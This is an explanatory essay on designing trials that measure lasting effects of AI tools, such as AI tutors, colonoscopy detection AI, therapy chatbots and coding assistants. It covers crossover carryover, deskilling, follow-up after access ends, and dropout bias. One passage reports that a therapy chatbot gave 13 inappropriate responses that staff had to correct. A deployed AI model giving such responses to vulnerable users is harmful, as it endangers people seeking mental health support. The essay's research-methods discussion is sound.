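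The researchers gave these warnings before anyone used the AI, so the experiments don't measure expectations that arise in one condition and persist into another. But they suggest that expectations affect the amount of other carryover. If one school introduces its AI tutor with a warning and another with praise, a washout that is long enough at one school may be too short at the other.

### Withdrawal as a measurement

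Carryover biases a crossover trial, but a school may want to measure it because pupils will sit their exams without the AI tutor. The school can run a parallel trial, withdraw the tutor at the end, and give the same unaided test to the pupils who used it and to a control group that never had it.

Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment of this kind in high-school mathematics, with a tutor based on GPT-4. Unrestricted access improved students' performance during practice but reduced it once they had to work unaided, according to a summary in *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*. A version with guardrails designed to support learning largely avoided the harm. A crossover trial of the unrestricted tutor could have made that harm look like a benefit, as in the last row of the first table. But the Middlebury undergraduates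 described earlier may have kept some of their advantage a week after using AI, so the effect of withdrawal probably depends on what people used the AI for.

In a randomised withdrawal trial of an AI tutor, all pupils use the tutor at first, then a random half lose it. Suppose pupils who keep the tutor average 68, those who lose it average 63, and similar pupils who never had it average 64. Comparing the first two groups gives an effect of 5 points, but one of those points comes from dependence on the tutor. Measuring that dependence requires a group that never had the tutor. Participants must also be willing to give up the tool, and many of METR's developers later were not.

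### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken professionals' unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The centres then used the AI on some dates and not on others. The researchers compared the detection rate in examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

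The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The team left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

If the AI caused the fall, the same effect would also distort trials that compare AI days with non-AI days. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in 30% of examinations with AI. The AI seems to add 7.6 points when compared with non-AI days in the same months (22.4%), but only 1.6 points when compared with the doctors' earlier performance (28.4%).

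The fall may have other causes. Days were randomly assigned to AI or no AI, but the fall is a difference between two periods, and no centre went without AI throughout. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and listed general trends, the season and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so important differences between the periods could remain.

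The fall's medical importance is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, was almost the same before and after, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. But the study could not have ruled out an increase or decrease of nearly half.

A later Norwegian trial removed the AI completely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

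| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds of finding a polyp after removal, relative to before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

For experienced doctors, the interval excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, but a smaller loss would be consistent with both studies. The AI made no detectable difference to these doctors while they were using it. Perhaps they paid it little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it.

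The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. On average, their examinations after removal took place about 17 months after those before AI, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some deskilling. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the odds ratio, which allows for differences between doctors, was 1.03. The rise almost disappears in the odds ratio probably because three of the seven doctors, who had relatively low detection rates from the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The odds ratio doesn't adjust for differences between patients. In the last phase, patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes should raise detection, so they could also have hidden some deskilling.

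Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the AI is removed. The Polish doctors may instead have kept their skill but been less vigilant on days without the AI's prompts. The Norwegian results aren't enough to decide between these explanations because they average over the whole period after removal, which could hide a dip in the first week or two. Researchers could look for such a dip by reporting detection week by week and randomly choosing which doctors lose the AI.

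Other studies show little sign of lasting harm, but their designs are no stronger. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, although doctors' growing experience could have offset any decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but it covered only six doctors, whose abilities may have differed from the start.

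### When a break makes the AI new again

A long washout can itself introduce bias, because a response that has weakened through habituation tends to recover after a break. This matters when participants already use AI, or when a trial switches them back and forth several times. It isn't a problem in a two-period trial of a tool that nobody has used before, since each person starts using it only once.

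Suppose the school's pupils use the tutor every day, its lasting effect is 0.20 standard deviations, and its novelty has worn off. To prevent carryover, the school bans the tutor for four weeks before each two-week test period. If the break restores a novelty boost of 0.20, which fades with a τ of three weeks as in the earlier model, the school will measure an average effect of about 0.35. If carryover would have biased the result by only 0.05, the washout has made the estimate worse. Pupils may also be out of practice with the tutor after the break, which would lower the estimate.

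Shortening the washout doesn't fully solve this, because the period without AI is also a break. Pupils who get the tutor second will return to it after a longer absence than pupils who get it first, so the amount of renewed novelty may differ between the two groups.

A run-in at the start of each period deals with this better than an empty gap, because pupils start the new condition straight away. If the school used six-week periods and counted only the last three weeks of each, the restored novelty would add about 0.05 instead of 0.15, and pupils without the tutor would have three weeks to return to their usual way of working. But a run-in can't make pupils forget algebra the tutor has already taught them.

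### Choosing between crossover and parallel groups

A crossover works best when the AI's effect starts and stops with its use and each period can have new test items. A good example is a trial measuring how much time an AI saves experienced radiologists on each scan. If participants already use the tool routinely, or need time to adjust when it is introduced or withdrawn, each period should begin with a run-in.

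Parallel groups are safer than a crossover when the AI may change what people know, how they work or how attached they feel to it, since these changes can outlast any practical washout. They are also better for studying first reactions, because people can be new to a tool only once. For the algebra tutor, the school should use parallel groups and finish with an unaided test.

With few participants, a crossover trial can be more accurate than a parallel trial despite some carryover. In the example where 3 points persist after the tutor is withdrawn, the crossover has a bias of 1.5 points. With 100 pupils, its typical error from bias and chance together is about 2.2 points, compared with 3.2 for a parallel trial. With 1,000 pupils, the crossover's error is about 1.6 points and the parallel trial's is about 1.0, because more pupils reduce chance error but not bias. The parallel trial becomes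 more accurate above about 340 pupils.

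## Follow-up, dropout and refusal

A parallel trial can keep measuring people for months, but the school has to decide whether pupils keep the algebra tutor during that time. If it takes the tutor away at Christmas and tests everyone in March, it learns whether the benefit lasts without the tutor. If pupils keep the tutor until March, it learns whether the benefit lasts with continued use. The answers can be completely different, just as glasses improve people's sight only while they wear them.

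A follow-up can show novelty wearing off only if participants still have access to the tool. If a benefit shrinks after access has ended, people may have forgotten what they learned, or the problem the tool helped with may have come back.

### After access ends

Some effects of a single conversation with an AI last for weeks. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it by responding to the reasons each person had given. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes. A control group talked to the AI about a neutral topic, so both groups chatted with an AI.

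In the original analysis of the first experiment, belief on a scale from 0 to 100 fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Belief had barely changed when the team asked again after ten days and after two months. The confidence interval for the two-month change excludes a rebound of more than about 2.3 points. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When the team assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points.

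In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published corrected data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses of both experiments from 2,190 to 2,044. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later. Demand effects could have contributed, because participants rated the same statement each time and knew that the researchers' AI had argued against it. But politeness towards a computer program seems unlikely to explain a drop of this size two months later.

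Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested whether people learn to check claims for themselves, which is a more demanding kind of lasting effect. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged real news photographs, some with false captions. One group then worked through a five-step conversation with a fact-checking chatbot, which asked them to compare the picture, the caption and outside evidence. Others received a written explanation, links to sources or no correction.

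Of the three corrections, only the chatbot had a detectable effect on accuracy, improving people's judgments by about 0.10 standard deviations compared with no correction. A week later, when everyone judged captions without help, none of the corrections had a detectable advantage.

Jaidka and colleagues suspect that the chatbot may have done some harm, because people trusted its verdicts instead of learning its method. Over the week, the chatbot group lost 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the control group, after an initial gain of about 0.07. But chance could plausibly explain the loss (p = 0.09). The declines were clearer in India and Singapore, though they appeared under different ways of choosing the test items. One American result went the other way. The study is good evidence that a single session taught people little that lasted, but only weak evidence that it made them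 worse.

These two studies don't conflict. Costello and colleagues asked whether people still held a changed opinion about a statement they had discussed, whereas Jaidka and colleagues also asked whether people could judge new claims. The initial effect on conspiracy beliefs was also about twelve times as large in standard deviations, so a partial loss would have been much easier to detect.

### A waiting list that changed the result

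In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (Tong, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a benefit seemed to disappear within days. The team randomly assigned 285 adults in Hong Kong to a waiting list or to ten short chatbot sessions on topics such as stress and loneliness. The chatbots followed scripts and offered multiple-choice replies. The chatbot group did one session a day and could revisit completed sessions for a week afterwards.

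One main outcome was how strongly people intended to use digital self-care in the coming week, rated from 1 to 7.

| Group | Start | Day 11 | Day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 3.49 | 3.99 | 3.31 |
| Waiting list | 3.64 | 3.11 | 3.12 |

On day 11, intention was 0.88 points higher in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group, a fairly large effect. But slightly more than half of the change in the gap since the start came from a fall in the waiting-list group. By day 21 the chatbot group was back at about its starting level, and its remaining lead of 0.19 points could easily be due to chance.

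The scores may have depended more on who could use the chatbots than on who wanted to look after their mental health. One of the questionnaire's three items asked how likely people were to use the online well-being programme during the following week. People on the waiting list knew they couldn't use the chatbots yet. The chatbot group had a week of free access ahead on day 11, but that access had ended by day 21.

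Tong and colleagues call the last measurement a one-month follow-up, but their procedure places it on day 21, only about four days after access ended. A measurement that early could show whether a benefit disappeared within days, but not whether a remaining benefit lasted until the end of the month.

The waiting list was still useful, because without it the researchers might have reported a benefit that kept growing after people stopped using the chatbots. Overall well-being in the chatbot group rose from 5.97 out of 10 at the start to 6.19 on day 11 and 6.67 on day 21, but by day 21 it had also reached 6.62 on the waiting list. Tong and colleagues suggest that people on the list had found other help, though something unrelated to the trial, such as the time of year, could have raised well-being in both groups.

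The same problem affects the trial's result for self-care behaviour, such as exercising and eating well. The paper describes the improvement as sustained because the chatbot group still scored higher on day 21 than at the start. The chatbot group's advantage over the waiting list was only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.20.

Malgaroli (2025) followed 305 users of a generative AI mental health chatbot for ten weeks. The study had no control group, so its results can't distinguish the chatbot's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway.

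An active control avoids the disappointment of a waiting list, but if both groups improve, it can be unclear how much of the improvement the programmes caused. Oluwole, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Digital cognitive behavioral therapy versus Education for chronic pain in adults*, randomly assigned 359 people with sickle cell disease to one of two 12-week programmes. Both used a scripted chatbot and a human health coach, but one taught techniques for coping with pain and the other taught facts about the disease. After six months, scores for how much pain interfered with daily life had fallen by 2.1 points in the coping group and 2.7 in the education group, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. After twelve months, the improvements were 1.5 and 1.9 points.

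Both groups therefore kept most of a small improvement for about nine months after the programmes ended. Coaching may have caused it, or both chatbots may have helped. People also tend to join a pain trial when their pain is unusually bad, so some of them might have improved without any programme. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't rule this out.

### Under continued use

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, reports an example of the second kind of follow-up. The trial recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to test Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built with generative AI. For four weeks the treatment group received daily prompts to use Therabot, and for the next four they could still use it but received no prompts. The control group was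 on a waiting list for all eight weeks.

After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting-list group, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Symptoms were still lower in the Therabot group after eight weeks.

Participants still had Therabot at eight weeks, so the result shows only that the advantage persisted for a month after the prompts stopped, not that the benefit outlasted the treatment. That is useful because ordinary users seldom have a research team reminding them to log in. To find out whether people stay well without Therabot, the researchers would have had to remove it and measure symptoms again some weeks later.

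The trial also gave people more support than many products do. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses from the chatbot. Some participants may have felt better partly because they knew professionals were watching. Heinz and colleagues recommend an active control for future trials.

### How dropout can make a tool look better

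Novelty can fade during a longer trial, but participants also have more time to leave. In 2005 the health researcher Gunther Eysenbach proposed a "law of attrition", under which a substantial share of participants in any trial of an online health tool will stop using the tool or stop answering the researchers. He treated these as separate kinds of loss. A pupil who stops using the algebra tutor in October can still sit the test in March, while one who changes schools may be lost to the trial even if they loved the tutor. Eysenbach also described a common pattern in which people keep using a tool for a while out of curiosity, then many leave and only committed users remain.

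Fewer than 10% of users are still using a typical commercial health app after 90 days, according to figures cited in *Achieving clinically meaningful outcomes in digital health* (Eiselt, Kirkendall et al., 2026). Many more people keep using the apps in trials, partly because trials pay participants, help them get started and recruit unusually motivated people. This alone can make the average benefit larger in a trial than in ordinary use. Suppose an app improves health by 5 points among people who keep using it and does nothing for anyone else. The average benefit would be 4 points in a trial where 80% of participants are still using the app at the end, but only half a point among ordinary users if 10% of them are still using it.

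Missing answers cause a different problem. Suppose 200 pupils rate the algebra tutor from 1 to 10. 100 like it and 100 don't, and every pupil's opinion falls by half a point over the year. By the last month, 10 of the pupils who liked it have stopped answering, along with 60 of those who didn't.

| Pupils | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Those who liked the tutor | 100 pupils, average 8 | 90 pupils, average 7.5 |
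| Those who disliked it | 100 pupils, average 4 | 40 pupils, average 3.5 |
| Everyone who answered | 200 pupils, average 6.0 | 130 pupils, average 6.3 |

The average rises although no pupil's opinion improved. The school can correct this by following only the 130 who answered both times. Their average fell from 6.8 to 6.3, the true decline of half a point. But that comparison works here only because the opinions of the pupils who left fell by the same amount as those of the pupils who stayed. In practice, many probably leave because their opinion has fallen further. If the school assumes nothing about the 70 missing pupils, their ratings could be anywhere from 1 to 10, and the average for all 200 could be from 4.4 to 7.6.

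In Tong and colleagues' trial, 27% of the chatbot group had stopped answering by day 21, compared with 9% of the waiting list. The people who left had started with worse depression and anxiety, which made the remaining chatbot users look healthier. Among those who still answered, the chatbot group's depression score was 0.29 points lower than the waiting list's. When the team used a statistical model to account for missing answers, the gap was 0.05 points.

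Models of this kind usually assume that answers are "missing at random". Despite the name, the assumption can hold even if distressed people drop out more often. It requires only that people who left would have gone on to score like people with similar earlier scores who stayed. It fails if somebody felt fine on day 11, got worse the next week and stopped answering for that reason, because the decline would not show in their earlier answers.

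Equal dropout in both groups is reassuring, but different kinds of people may have left each group. In the sickle cell trial, 43% of the coping group and 44% of the education group had dropped out by twelve months. Women and people without jobs were more likely to stay. Oluwole and colleagues therefore added a model that estimates pain and dropout together, which allows people whose pain is worse than their records predict to be more or less likely to leave. This relaxes the usual assumption that dropout depends only on recorded data. However, the researchers still have to specify how pain and dropout are connected, and they can't check that choice without the missing answers.

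### When AI keeps people in the trial

An AI tool can affect who stays in a trial. In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026) gave two groups of Japanese adults the same six-week online therapy course for depression. In one group, an older type of language-processing software than today's chatbots responded to participants' written exercises with sympathy and advice. In the other, an animated character made neutral remarks such as "Uh-huh". The researchers told both groups only that the course used "the latest technology", so neither knew which version it had. A third group was on a waiting list.

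About half of each course group did an exercise in the first week. By the sixth week, participation had fallen to about 30% without AI and a little over 40% with it. In the team's model, a person's odds of taking part fell by about 25% each week without AI and 8% with it. The higher participation with AI did not lead to lower depression scores. Three months after the course, scores averaged 7.4 with AI, 7.2 without it and 7.9 on the waiting list, and chance could explain the differences.

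So and colleagues also analysed people who had completed at least three of the six sessions. After three months, the share with scores high enough to suggest major depression was 15 percentage points lower in the AI group than on the waiting list. This is much weaker evidence. The AI group fell from 396 people to the 149 who had symptoms at the start and persisted with the course, while the waiting list still included all 317 people with symptoms. People who persist with a course may have more energy or time, and might have recovered better than others even without it. The result was also barely significant, and at the end of the course only the group without AI had shown a similar advantage.

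For a similar reason, the sympathetic feedback may look more effective than it was. People who received it in the first week had about ten times the odds of taking part later. But they had to do an exercise to receive it, so the comparison may partly be between people who had started the course and people who hadn't.

The usual protection against such comparisons is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they used the tool. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, chose it as their main analysis after finding that dropout was higher with a therapy chatbot than with ordinary ChatGPT. Only 17 of 44 people completed all nine sessions with the therapy chatbot, compared with 38 of 60 with ChatGPT. If the people it didn't help were more likely to quit, an analysis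 of only those who finished would have overstated the therapy chatbot's benefit. With everyone included, both chatbots reduced depression more than no treatment did on one of two questionnaires, and neither was detectably better than the other. The researchers stopped measuring after three weeks, so it is unknown whether the improvement lasted.

Reporting guidelines make these problems easier to see. CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials, asks researchers to state how many people each group lost and why. Eysenbach led an extension for online health tools, CONSORT-EHEALTH, which also encourages researchers to show how many participants were still using the tool over time. In their report, So and colleagues followed both guidelines. But neither sets a minimum length of follow-up or requires an active control, because they cover only reporting.

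A trial can have an excellent control and still not measure lasting effects. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a double-blind comparison of two versions of the therapy chatbot Woebot, one with generative AI and one with scripted rules only. The design isolated the contribution of generative AI unusually well, but the trial lasted two weeks and had no follow-up.

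### What a selection correction assumes

When most participants drop out, researchers sometimes try to estimate how the missing people would have answered. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI characters. Only 439 of them (37.1%) took the follow-up survey about a year later.

The loss is less worrying given that about 60% of the original group had stopped using Prolific, the website where the team recruited them. More than 90% of the roughly 480 people the team could still reach took part. But those who returned were not typical, since they had begun with lower well-being, and heavy users of the chatbots were less likely to return than light users. Dropping out of the survey is therefore different from giving up the product. Among those who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots,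 and the team kept them in the main analysis by recording their use as zero.

To adjust for the missing people, Zhang and colleagues used a method named after the economist James Heckman. It first estimates each person's chance of returning from their answers to the first survey. Suppose somebody returned although everything known about them made that unlikely. They probably had some unmeasured reason to return, such as plenty of free time. If people with more free time also talk to chatbots more, the returners' average use will be too high. The method estimates the excess as

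excess = ρ × σ × λ

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on returning and those on chatbot use, and σ is the standard deviation of the unmeasured influences on use. λ rises as a person's chance of returning falls. For intensity of use, the team estimated ρ at 0.29. A person with a 37% chance of returning has a λ of about 1.02, so the correction is 0.30σ. For a person with an 80% chance, λ is 0.35 and the correction is 0.10σ.

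The formula depends on the unmeasured influences following a bell-shaped distribution. In practice, it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but has no separate effect on the outcome. Without one, the method can hardly distinguish a real relationship from the effect of who came back. The number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific seems to be this variable, since it was the strongest predictor of returning and the team left it out of the equations for chatbot use and well-being.

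That choice is reasonable but open to doubt. Somebody who spends hours a day on paid surveys may also use chatbots more and spend less time with other people, a measure central to the study's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. They caution that the correction cannot remove bias from unobserved differences.

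The survey also excluded anyone who tried Character.AI for a week and lost interest, because participants had to have used it for more than a month. About half had used it for more than a year. The survey is therefore better suited to studying established users than to predicting what will happen to a newcomer.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

Some people are missing from a trial because they like the tool too much to risk having to work without it. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to update its finding that AI slowed experienced developers down. The new experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. As in that trial, developers submitted their own tasks, and METR randomised which ones they could do with AI.

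Many developers declined to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

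METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers these figures a probable lower bound on the effect of the tools available at the time.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, for an average saving of 26%. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the rest is about 16%. Randomisation can't correct this error, because tasks are randomised after the developer has chosen which ones to submit. The trial gives a fair estimate only for the submitted tasks.

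Some selection also happened after randomisation. Developers were less likely to finish tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one developer finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest of these tasks, the recorded times without AI would be too short and AI would again look less useful than it was. Other errors could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken, and some said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI.

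People may refuse to work without AI even if it doesn't save them time. They may misjudge how much time it saves, as developers did in METR's first trial, or refuse because work without it has become less pleasant. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Refusal is likely to be most common once a tool has become routine, which is when researchers most want to measure its lasting effect.

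METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of the keenest users might refuse to join. A school that tried to take a popular AI tutor away from half its pupils would face the same trade-off. It could at least ask families who refuse for permission to use their children's ordinary test results, and check how those pupils differ from pupils whose families agreed.
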